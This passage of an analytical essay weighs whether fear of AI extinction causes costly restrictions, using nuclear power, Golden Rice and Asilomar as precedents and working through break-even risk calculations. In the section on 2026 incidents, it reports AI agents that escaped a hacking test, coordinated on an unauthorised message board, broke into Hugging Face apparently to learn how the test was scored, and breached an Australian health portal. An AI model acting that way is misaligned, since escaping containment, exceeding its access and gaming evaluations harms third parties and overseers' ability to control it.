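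Limits on data centres are potentially the broadest restriction. In July 2026 the Washington Examiner carried a video about New York governor Kathy Hochul's one-year ban on AI construction. A construction ban applies equally to a building where a company will train the next frontier model and one that will run software for hospitals. It gives critics a better example than any of the frontier bills of a rule that restricts both useful and dangerous systems.

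The public opposes data centres for reasons such as electricity bills and blackouts, which appear to have little to do with extinction. The Center for American Progress attributes anger at data centres to general distrust of AI, and doubts that rules for frontier models alone would relieve it. Karpf wants to use fights over data centres to slow the industry, and he dismisses the idea that superintelligent AI will kill everyone. He fears that companies will make everything worse by rushing towards an imaginary future.

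Some governments have meanwhile become more permissive. Utah already allowed one company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. On 5 October 2026, less than a month after Coxon's resignation, the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne without the patient seeing a doctor. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

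Utah is also the home state of Celeste Maloy, the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act. Her state is letting a narrow medical tool do more while she tries to give the federal government the power to stop frontier models. This is only one state, and acne is a mild condition. But if fear of extinction made officials hostile to all AI, they could easily have refused a program that replaces a doctor's visit.

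### How much restriction comes from existential concern

The answer depends on what counts as existential concern. If it means fear that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently escape human control, its clearest legal results are the state transparency laws, which don't keep useful tools from anyone. The measures that kept models from the public in 2026 lasted between 12 days and about two months, and the reasons given were hacking and national security. Chatbot rules and opposition to data centres mostly have other causes.

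A critic could reasonably use a wider definition. When an AI system escapes from its test environment and attacks another company, people who fear extinction see a small version of what they have been predicting. Lawmakers may take such an incident more seriously because they have heard those predictions. On that view, existential concern contributed to the kill switch bill and all three of the larger ones, and it will have led to substantial restrictions if Congress passes any of them. But the incidents would then be at least as responsible, since Congress had ignored similar predictions for years before they happened.

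Stated reasons can also mislead. Messages about extinction do badly in tests, so some campaigners who want to limit data centres because they fear superintelligence may talk in public about electricity bills instead. Karpf thinks insiders' warnings are wrong but is willing to let people treat them as one more argument for halting construction. Counting the reasons that politicians give would miss such cases. Researchers could look for them by checking how much of the funding for local campaigns against data centres comes from donors who also fund work on extinction.

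## What happened to nuclear power, modified crops and biological weapons

Restrictions on AI are too recent for anyone to have measured the harm they do, so critics point to older technologies. Andrew Ng wrote in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that oil companies had spent years creating fear of nuclear energy, and he blamed the resulting slowdown for "millions of premature deaths from air pollution". Supporters of genetically modified crops make a similar complaint about rice that contains vitamin A.

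A reactor accident is widely known, but the people who die because a coal plant ran in place of a reactor are scattered across a country and over many years, and their death certificates list heart disease or stroke. Voters who reject nuclear power therefore notice the danger they avoided but overlook the danger from coal. If fear delays an AI system that could have helped cure a disease, its victims will be even harder to identify, because nobody will know which patients the cure would have saved.

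### Counting the deaths

Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated how many people would have died if coal and gas had supplied all the electricity that reactors generated between 1971 and 2009. They took death rates from European research. Coal kills about 28.7 people per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours), mostly through air pollution, while gas kills 2.8 and nuclear power 0.07. They assumed that coal would have replaced the reactors that ran most steadily and gas the rest, which works out at about 95 per cent coal. At those rates, the number of deaths that each terawatt-hour of nuclear power prevented is:

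(0.95 × 28.7) + (0.05 × 2.8) − 0.07 ≈ 27

Over nearly four decades, the total came to about 1.84 million. By the same method, nuclear power itself caused about 4,900 deaths, or roughly 1/370 as many. The true death rate for coal could be anywhere from a quarter of the estimate to four times as high, but even the lowest rate is almost a hundred times the rate for nuclear power.

Benjamin Sovacool and other researchers disputed the study. Judging by Kharecha and Hansen's *Response to comment* (2013), the critics objected that it treated nuclear power as the only major alternative to fossil fuels and used the worst estimates for coal. Kharecha and Hansen denied both claims. The first objection has little force for the past, because wind, solar and other renewables apart from hydropower supplied only 2 per cent of the world's electricity even in the 2000s. It matters more for Kharecha and Hansen's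 projection that nuclear power could prevent between 420,000 and 7 million further deaths by 2050. They treat this projection as an upper limit because renewables could provide much of the same benefit.

Kharecha and Hansen counted the lives saved by reactors that ran. A critic who cites nuclear power as a precedent against AI warnings needs to know how many lives the reactors that fear kept from opening would have saved.

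In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) tried to estimate that loss. They found that growth in the number of nuclear plants fell immediately after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 and never recovered, mainly in democracies. By extending the earlier trend, they calculated that the world has 389 fewer plants than it would have had, according to a passage quoted in Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*. They then used satellite measurements of air pollution to estimate that this shortfall led to the loss of 318 million years of life, including 141 million in the United States. The slowdown also made nuclear power itself more dangerous, because operators kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and old reactors have more accidents.

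Makarin and colleagues warn that the figure of 318 million "should not be interpreted literally", and they could not put a value on the meltdowns that a smaller industry avoided. Extending the trend is also doubtful for the United States, where construction would have fallen steeply even if Chernobyl had never happened. Reactors take many years to build, so American utilities had decided a decade earlier to build the plants that opened in the early 1980s. They stopped ordering new reactors for roughly thirty years after 1978, before either Chernobyl or the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

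### Germany and Japan after Fukushima

The closures that followed the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan provide better evidence, because working reactors stopped and economists could see what replaced them. Germany shut eight of its seventeen reactors almost immediately and two more by 2017. In *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha trained an algorithm on hourly data from German power stations to predict how much each would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The economists estimated the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

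Their earlier working paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), gave a higher figure of $12 billion a year, and the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* took its headline from that version. The estimate fell before publication, but the conclusion was still that German policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to judge the closures worth the cost. emLab's *Out of phase* notes that 81 per cent of residents still backed the phase-out in a 2015 survey.

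Part of the harm came from Germany closing its reactors before its coal plants. A government just as frightened of reactors could have closed the coal plants first and avoided most of these deaths.

Japan's last working reactor shut in May 2012. Utilities burned imported fuel instead, and by the end of 2014 household electricity prices had risen by 38 per cent in the Tokyo region but only 15 per cent in Chugoku, which had used little nuclear power. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) used these regional differences to test whether expensive electricity made cold weather deadlier. Most Japanese homes outside the north use electricity for heating. The researchers found that when prices rose, people used less electricity, especially in winter, and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths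 in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014. Scaling up from those cities, which hold 28 per cent of the population, they put the national total at over 4,500.

Projections put the eventual deaths from Fukushima's radiation at 130. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a summary of the same research, adds an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, for a total of 1,362. That is slightly more than the estimated deaths in the 21 cities, so the claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident depends on the rest of Japan having responded as the big cities did. High oil prices also pushed up electricity bills in those years. But the estimate of deaths from the shutdown covers only deaths from cold, and burning more fossil fuel presumably also killed some people through air pollution.

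### Accidents, campaigners and cost

Most countries that gave up nuclear power did so after an accident. Public approval fell sharply after Chernobyl. The Carnegie Endowment calls Italy the most direct case, because a 1987 referendum led the country to close its existing plants and prohibit new ones. Japan stopped after an accident on its own soil.

Germany's retreat from nuclear power took longer and owed more to campaigners. Protesters had opposed nuclear sites since the 1970s, and Chernobyl's fallout reached much of the country. A coalition that included the Green Party came to power in 1998, twelve years after Chernobyl, and negotiated a complete phase-out. Angela Merkel's government then extended the lives of the newest reactors, but reversed this decision within weeks of the Fukushima accident, when about 250,000 people joined protests. Jarvis and colleagues found no change in the economics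 of German nuclear power that would explain the closures. The reactors would have run into the 2030s if Fukushima had not happened, but such a distant accident might not have led Germany to close them without the campaigners.

Austria is the clearest case of warnings turning a country against nuclear power without a disaster. In November 1978, four months before Three Mile Island, Austrians voted by less than one percentage point not to open a completed reactor at Zwentendorf. Parliament then banned nuclear power. Some voters wanted to embarrass the chancellor, who had supported the plant, but the case shows that fear of an accident can be enough to make a country give up a technology.

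Cost was the main obstacle to nuclear power in the United States. The estimate for two new reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and two utilities in South Carolina abandoned a similar pair in 2017 after spending billions. Critics reply that fear is one reason for the cost. Makarin and colleagues describe regulators who add requirements while a plant is under construction, in contrast to China, where recent reactors have taken four to six years and about $2 billion each. Nobody has cleanly separated the cost of useful safety measures from the cost of needless ones. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) found only a handful of statistical studies of how accidents affect nuclear construction. One of them, by Fuhrmann, found that richer countries build more reactors, which suggests that wealth matters as well as public attitudes.

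Some evidence supports Ng's claim about oil companies. Makarin and colleagues found that fossil-fuel donations to members of Congress increased after Chernobyl, and that members who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often. American newspapers with more fossil-fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy, but no more likely to speak about other safety issues.

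The timing fits poorly with Ng's argument, though. The fossil-fuel industry had lobbied against nuclear power since the 1950s, but its donations were associated with congressional votes against nuclear power only after Chernobyl. The accident seems to have influenced Congress much more than the decades of lobbying had. Worldwide nuclear capacity continued to rise after Chernobyl, but more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026).

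### Golden Rice

Modified crops are a better precedent for critics in one respect, because no accident set off opposition to them. Ordinary rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in their grain. In 1999 scientists produced a prototype with added genes that let the grain make beta-carotene too, which turns it yellow. A lack of vitamin A in the diet blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

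Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated the harm from delaying Golden Rice in India. Using an earlier study's pessimistic assumptions about the rice's benefits, they calculated that introducing it in 2002 would have saved 5.57 million healthy years of life at present value, about 1.4 million more than the 4.14 million saved by introducing it in 2012.

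They also estimated how large the Indian government's worries must have been to justify waiting. Their formula is:

G = N × (μ + (1 − q)h) ÷ (μ + h)

Here N is the net benefit of the rice, $2.76 billion if a healthy year is worth $500. The discount rate μ is about 3 per cent a year, and h is 0.1, so the doubts are expected to take ten years to settle. The chance that the worries will prove groundless, q, is one half. On these figures, G is about $1.7 billion. A government that expected to lose less than that from approving the rice should have approved it at once. Wesseler and Zilberman treat G as a measure of the opposition's power. In the same model, opponents gain most by raising new objections shortly before a decision, when officials expect an answer soon and have more reason to wait for it.

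But the formula treats any delay as a measure of fear, whatever caused it, and both calculations assume that the rice was ready in 2002. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*, a 2016 study by the anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover attributed the delay to poor results in Philippine test plots, where the modified strains yielded less than the ones farmers already grew. At the time, the rice's developers had not applied for approval in the Philippines. Activists destroyed one plot in 2013, but it was one of many. In Washington University in St. Louis' *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020), Stone and Glover called the 2002 date "silly", noting that the institute developing the rice still described it as unfinished in 2017.

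Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that the date came from experienced breeders and that regulation had slowed the breeding. Regulators approve each genetic insertion separately, so developers had to pick one and cross it into local varieties instead of trying many at once. That is a fair point, and it makes it hard to determine how much of the delay was due to opposition. But it does not support the estimate of 1.4 million, which requires a finished product at the start of the decade. The Philippines also greatly reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means while Golden Rice was being developed, though Wesseler and Zilberman reply that the problem persists in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

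The critics' case is much stronger for recent years, when campaigners' warnings stopped a finished product that had passed its safety review. PhilRice (2024), the government institute responsible for the crop, reported that the Philippines granted a commercial growing permit in July 2021 and that the Court of Appeals revoked it in April 2024. The Inquirer named Greenpeace and Masipag, a network of farmers and scientists, as leaders of the legal challenge. More than 40 academicians backed a 2024 statement by the country's science academy, NAST PHL, protesting that the ruling "unnecessarily delays its overdue innovations". Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025.

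The fear has led the Philippines to retreat from particular modified crops rather than from all of them. Farmers there have grown modified maize for more than 20 years, according to ISAAA (2026), an organisation that promotes such crops. In June 2026 Masipag was objecting to the approval of another modified rice, this one enriched with iron and zinc (Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*).

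### Why preventing accidents protects an industry

If accidents do most of the damage to a technology's reputation, the history of nuclear power partly supports the people who warn about risks. Kunreuther and Slovic argued that the main cost of another contained accident like Three Mile Island would come from the public's reaction. People might force a long interruption or even a shutdown of the whole industry, and the country would depend on more expensive and less reliable energy. They thought these losses could total tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. An operator that considers only injuries, repairs and cleanup will therefore spend far too little on safety.

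The calculation can be written like this:

value of prevention = fall in the chance of an accident × (direct damage + wider losses)

Suppose an accident would cause $1 billion of direct damage and $100 billion of wider losses, and a safety measure would cut its annual probability by 0.1 percentage points. The measure would be worth $101 million a year, but only $1 million if the wider losses were ignored.

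Fear itself also caused harm. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* describes a survey of Ukrainians twenty years after the disaster, in which people who had received a small extra dose of radiation were less satisfied with their lives.

Most of these losses fall on others, including rival companies. Fukushima's owner, for example, did not pay for Germany's reactor closures. A single operator therefore has too little reason to pay for prevention, which is an argument for industry-wide rules. Russell and Tegmark made a similar argument about AI when they warned that a local failure of control could slow research.

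Critics can also draw on Kunreuther and Slovic, who thought that the way experts assess and communicate risk helps to create stigma, because people mistake cautious worst-case estimates for likely outcomes. They advised experts to explain how uncertain such estimates are. Their argument supports spending heavily on safety, which engineers can do without frightening anyone. The difficulty for critics is that somebody usually has to argue for that spending, and companies may ignore arguments that nobody else has heard.

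### Biological weapons and Asilomar

People who want to restrict AI also cite precedents. Russell and Tegmark compared AI researchers who oppose autonomous weapons with the biologists and chemists who supported bans on biological and chemical weapons, and wrote that those bans "did not prevent the fields of biology and chemistry from flourishing".

They are right that biology flourished. Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the treaty banning such weapons took effect in 1975, just before the modern biotechnology industry began. Scientists' warnings helped bring about the ban, but so did military doubts that the weapons were useful to a country that already had nuclear ones. Neither an accident nor economics caused this retreat.

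The ban on biological weapons left other biological research legal because the treaty prohibits work based on its purpose. A laboratory may keep anthrax to develop a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The comparison with AI therefore suits a ban on autonomous weapons, which is how Russell and Tegmark used it. It suits a halt on frontier models much less well, because a halt would forbid training them whatever their purpose.

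The treaty also shows how a restriction can spare honest researchers without stopping dishonest ones. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. MIRI's draft treaty on AI includes inspectors for this reason, but they would also burden ordinary research more.

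The history of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, is a closer parallel to a pause on AI. In July 1974, a group of prominent biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to hold off on some experiments with the technique, including those that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or add genes from tumour viruses. They feared that such bacteria might escape and spread. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for potentially more dangerous experiments, and not to do a few experiments at all. The US government issued similar guidelines in 1976.

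The field grew quickly. Genentech started that same year, its scientists and their partners produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved the drug in 1982. The authorities relaxed the rules as experience accumulated without disasters.

The warning did spread alarm for a while. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, imposed a moratorium on the riskier experiments. The council allowed them again the next year under local safety rules, and Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology. A field can therefore recover within months, even after its scientists warn of a terrible danger and frighten a city.

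Nobody can tell whether biotechnology grew because of the pause or would have grown anyway. The pause was also easy to arrange because it lasted about seven months, affected a small group of researchers who mostly knew one another, and threatened no large industry. An AI pause would have to restrain companies that have raised tens of billions of dollars and governments that suspect each other of cheating.

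Asilomar also did not protect every later use of the technique from opposition. Diabetics accepted insulin from modified bacteria with little objection, while modified food met fierce resistance in the 1990s. Patients could see how the insulin helped them, but most shoppers gained nothing obvious from modified maize or soya and had other food to choose from.

### The AI incidents of 2026

AI has now had accidents too. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, could hack. The agents escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been looking for information about how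 OpenAI scored the test.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Members of the House of Representatives responded within the month with their kill switch bill. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. Earlier, in June, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the government did not hear of it until September. Information Age reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

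The limited evidence suggests that such incidents persuade people more than predictions do. Conservatives in Engagious's tests took the risk of catastrophe seriously only after hearing about the Hugging Face incident. Web users and members of Congress also paid more attention to real harms than to open letters.

The September national polls cannot separate the effect of the break-in from that of Jacob Coxon's resignation, because they followed both. Researchers could separate the two by giving some people an account of the break-in, others a warning and others both, then comparing the groups' views of frontier models and of ordinary tools.

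So far the incidents have not damaged AI the way Chernobyl damaged nuclear power. OpenAI still had 1.2 billion weekly users two months after the break-in. No one died, and most users lost nothing. If Kunreuther and Slovic are right, an incident that did kill people could cost the industry far more than it would have cost to prevent the break-in, and makers of harmless medical software might bear some of that cost.

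### Where the comparisons fail

A household cannot tell whether its electricity comes from uranium or coal, so it sees no difference when a reactor closes. Golden Rice had almost no consumers to defend it. AI is already in wide use, and many people would notice at once if a government took it away, so a wholesale retreat from AI is less likely than these precedents suggest. This wide use gives much less protection to a medical system that nobody has built yet, because that system has no users to defend it.

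AI is also general-purpose, so it has no single substitute. Economists could estimate the harm of closing German reactors because they knew that coal replaced much of the lost power and how many people coal kills. A hospital without a new AI model might rely on last year's model, a narrow tool or an overworked doctor, and the harm would differ in each case. The loss could be close to nothing or far greater than in any of the older cases.

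The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI is the kind of danger involved. Kharecha and Hansen could compare nuclear power with coal because researchers could measure the rate at which each had killed people. Even after Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident in history, engineers could correct the design of similar reactors. There is no record of earlier human extinctions from which to estimate the chance of one, and if an AI system permanently escaped human control, its makers would have no chance to correct it. AI's low death toll to date is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than nuclear power's long record, though it isn't evidence of danger either.

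Critics cite technologies that people feared too much, but people have also underestimated the dangers of some technologies. When American companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, public health experts warned that it would poison people. The industry prevailed, and the United States did not finish removing lead from fuel for ordinary cars until 1996. In 1925, someone could have dismissed the experts' warning by pointing to the most recent panic over a technology.

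## Weighing lost benefits against reduced risk

Step 4 of the charge is that the benefits lost outweigh the risk removed. Judging this claim means comparing the deaths of patients waiting for a cure with a small change in the chance that everybody dies. Philosophers and economists have made this comparison in several ways, and their answers depend heavily on whose lives they count and how much they expect AI to improve human health.

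### The case for speed

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, made a moral case for developing AI quickly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his view that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. Fortune (2023) quotes his claim that "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives", which he followed by calling deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder". According to 404 Media, he also listed "existential risk", along with sustainability and tech ethics, among the names of a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology.

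A government that holds back a life-saving treatment without good reason is responsible for avoidable deaths, and even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make that complaint about drug regulators. The argument doesn't depend on the word "murder", which is wrong for a legislator who delays an AI model to prevent a disaster, since the legislator isn't trying to kill anyone.

The argument is strongest for people who are already old or ill. Someone with advanced cancer can't wait a few years for better medicine the way a healthy 25-year-old can. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want advanced AI sooner than the comfortable and secure. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. He rejects the common comparison between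 building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette goes home safely, whereas humanity has no safe option, since everyone now alive will die if nothing changes.

Andreessen's lines about lost lives cover only the deaths that could result from slowing AI development. If faster development makes a catastrophe more likely, it puts lives at risk too, so someone can agree with him that every preventable death matters and still want to slow down.

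### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom was once the best-known defender of the opposite ranking. His paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with an argument for speed far more extreme than Andreessen's. If humanity eventually settles the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, it could support so many people that, by his most cautious estimate, every second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives.

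He then showed that the same reasoning favours safety. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, reducing the risk of never getting there by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He concluded that a utilitarian's first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk.

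The conclusion depends on Bostrom's assumption that the aim is to maximise total well-being. On that assumption, a good life that never begins is a loss comparable to a good life cut short, however far in the future it would have been. Many people reject this assumption. On a person-affecting view, extinction is terrible because it kills the people who exist, and nobody is wronged by never having been born.

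In the last part of the same paper, Bostrom wrote that someone who holds that view has to balance the risk that people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe. *Astronomical Waste* therefore gives a reason to always rank safety above speed only if one accepts its premise about future people.

Shulman and Thornley object in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that accepting the premise would require humanity to reduce existential risk even if this demanded extreme sacrifices from the present generation, and that no democratic government could adopt such a policy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

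### The break-even risk reduction

A simple calculation shows how much safety a delay has to buy if only people now alive count, which is the assumption most favourable to the critics. A delay costs a certain number of lives each year. It also lowers the chance of extinction, and the average number of lives this saves is the fall in that chance multiplied by the world's population. The two are equal when:

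break-even risk reduction = (lives lost per year of delay × years of delay) ÷ world population

The world has about 8.2 billion people. If a year's delay leads to one million deaths, it must lower the chance of extinction by 1 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.012 percentage points, for the expected lives saved to equal the lives lost. A delay that lowered the chance from 5 per cent to 4.98 per cent would save more lives in expectation than it lost.

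The assumed figure of one million is fairly generous, at about twenty times the number of deaths per year that Kharecha and Hansen estimated nuclear power had prevented. As an upper limit, if AI could immediately prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, the break-even reduction would be about 0.73 percentage points for a one-year delay and about 3.7 for a five-year delay.

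Even if new treatments take years to test and distribute, a delay could still lead to as many deaths as the upper limit. Suppose AI's contribution to medicine grows by two million lives a year until, after thirty years, it prevents 60 million deaths annually. A one-year delay at the start would mean two million more deaths in each of those thirty years, or 60 million in total. The loss would be smaller if researchers caught up afterwards, and some of those who died would be people not yet born today. Still, a critic who expects AI to eventually transform medicine has a reason to care about a delay now.

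The calculation also gives every death equal weight, although most people who die in a given year are old and extinction would kill children too. If a death caused by delay takes ten years of life and the average person would lose forty to extinction, the break-even figures fall to a quarter of their previous values, or about 0.003 and 0.18 percentage points. Supporters of faster development can reply that if AI makes it possible to reverse ageing, an 80-year-old has as many years to lose as a child.

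If future people count as they do in *Astronomical Waste*, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. A one-year delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

### How large the risk might be

A delay cannot remove more existential risk than AI poses. The best-known estimates of that risk come from a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, and the mean was above 10 per cent.

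Other groups have given lower figures. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament on existential risks, AI specialists gave a median chance of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent. The tournament question was also narrower than the survey's, which covered permanent loss of human control as well as extinction. Estimates range from Jensen Huang's zero to the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares.

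These numbers are all forecasts rather than measurements. Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on civilisation, and superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months or a few years. The survey and the tournament also came before the AI abilities and incidents of 2026, which might have raised or lowered the estimates.

The table shows what share of the total risk a one-year delay would have to remove in order to break even.

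| Chance of extinction without the delay | Share to remove if the delay costs 1 million lives | Share to remove if it costs 60 million lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12% | 7% |
| 5% | 0.24% | 15% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 73% |
| 0.38% | 3.2% | Impossible |
| 0 | Impossible | Impossible |

For somebody who puts the risk at 5 per cent, a year of extra safety research would have to remove only one part in 400 of that risk to be worthwhile in the million-life column. In the last column it would have to remove about a seventh, and whether it could depends on how quickly researchers are learning to control these systems.

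A critic who merely doubts the danger can't justify using Huang's estimate of zero risk in the calculation, because that takes great confidence. Someone who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Huang is right, and a 10 per cent chance that the true risk is 5 per cent, should act on a risk of 0.5 per cent.

### When to operate

Bostrom's 2026 paper works through the timing in more detail. He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. People now alive can expect to live about 40 more years on average. He assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, and if that rate never rose with age, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy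 when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent, but that threshold depends heavily on the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to about 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure doesn't mean that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, because "now or never" isn't the real choice. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer. Bostrom's next model therefore has the risk fall steadily while people continue to die of other causes, and gives the best length of delay as:

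t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ is the present death rate and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately.

If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months when the initial risk is 20 per cent and about nine years when it is 50 per cent. In both cases, the launch goes ahead while the risk of killing everyone is still nearly 19 per cent, because by then the ordinary deaths during another year of waiting would outweigh the gain in safety.

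These delays are short partly because Bostrom's basic model assumes a constant death rate. For people to live another 40 years on average, that rate has to be 2.5 per cent a year. The actual rate is about 0.7 per cent, because much of the world's population is young, so the model overstates deaths in the first years of waiting by a factor of more than three. With a realistic death rate, the best delay from a starting risk of 20 per cent grows from eight months to roughly ten years, and the risk at launch falls to about 7 per cent. Bostrom's argument that existing people have a strong interest in AI's benefits still holds, but his finding that most worthwhile delays are modest looks much less secure.

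Bostrom also considers when a pause would do the most good. He expects safety research to move fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could then test the system itself and use it in their work. On this assumption, he often recommends pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, and sometimes developing faster up to that point. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Although he wrote the paper to show the harm of waiting, he still recommends some waiting, but at a later stage than most people who want a pause have in mind.

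*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations. In a preface to an online version, Bostrom wrote that he had planned to analyse timing from their point of view too, but had left this out because of length and might never get to it. He added that other important factors would affect which timeline was best overall. The paper therefore works out the balance that he had said 23 years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste*, a person-affecting view would require, and doesn't retract the earlier paper.

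Some people alive today don't want to take the risk of advanced AI. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, replied that he was concerned an AI apocalypse might kill him before he reached 65. He called the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Riches and cures

The charge often concerns lost economic growth as well as lost lives. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has modelled how much danger of extinction faster growth is worth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI makes people 10 per cent richer every year but that each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. He says openly that the risk figures are "completely made up", because he wants to see which assumptions matter. In his model, society should keep using AI until:

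value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and economists typically value a year of that person's life at around $250,000, so the left side is about 6. The right side is 10 ÷ 1, or 10. As people become richer, they value an extra year of life more relative to extra money, so the left side rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

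How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money stops improving people's lives. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, they should continue for 40 years, ending up 55 times richer after accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra money falls faster, as economists more often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, 57 per cent richer after accepting a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the right side is only 5, so they should never start.

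In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a single gamble and calculates the highest risk worth taking. The table gives his results for three values of γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. In the middle columns, AI brings only economic benefits. In the last column, it also halves the death rate, so people live for 200 years instead of 100.

| γ | Growth rises to 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
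|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth isn't worth a large risk of extinction, because someone who already has everything she needs gains little from having more. But Jones notes that longer life is measured "in the same units" as that risk, so its value doesn't shrink in the same way.

At γ = 2, the researchers' median estimates of extinction risk, 5 to 10 per cent, are at or above the acceptable limit if AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year, but well below the limit if it also halves the death rate. Slower income growth, which ITIF listed first among the losses in 2016, is therefore a weak reason to accept an extinction risk of that size, and Andreessen's argument about medicine is much stronger.

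However, Jones's models don't settle whether to delay. He mentions that waiting might be best while safety research can still reduce the risk, but he leaves this out of the calculation. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds growth from sources other than AI. People then become richer even without AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, Houlden also found that some pauses were worthwhile.

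The benefits may also arrive more slowly than the dangers. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the slowest steps in a process limit how much AI can speed it up. An AI system might propose a thousand drugs in a day, but hospitals would still need to test them on patients. An attacker, by contrast, may need to damage only one weak link, such as a bank's software or a virology laboratory, to cause great harm.

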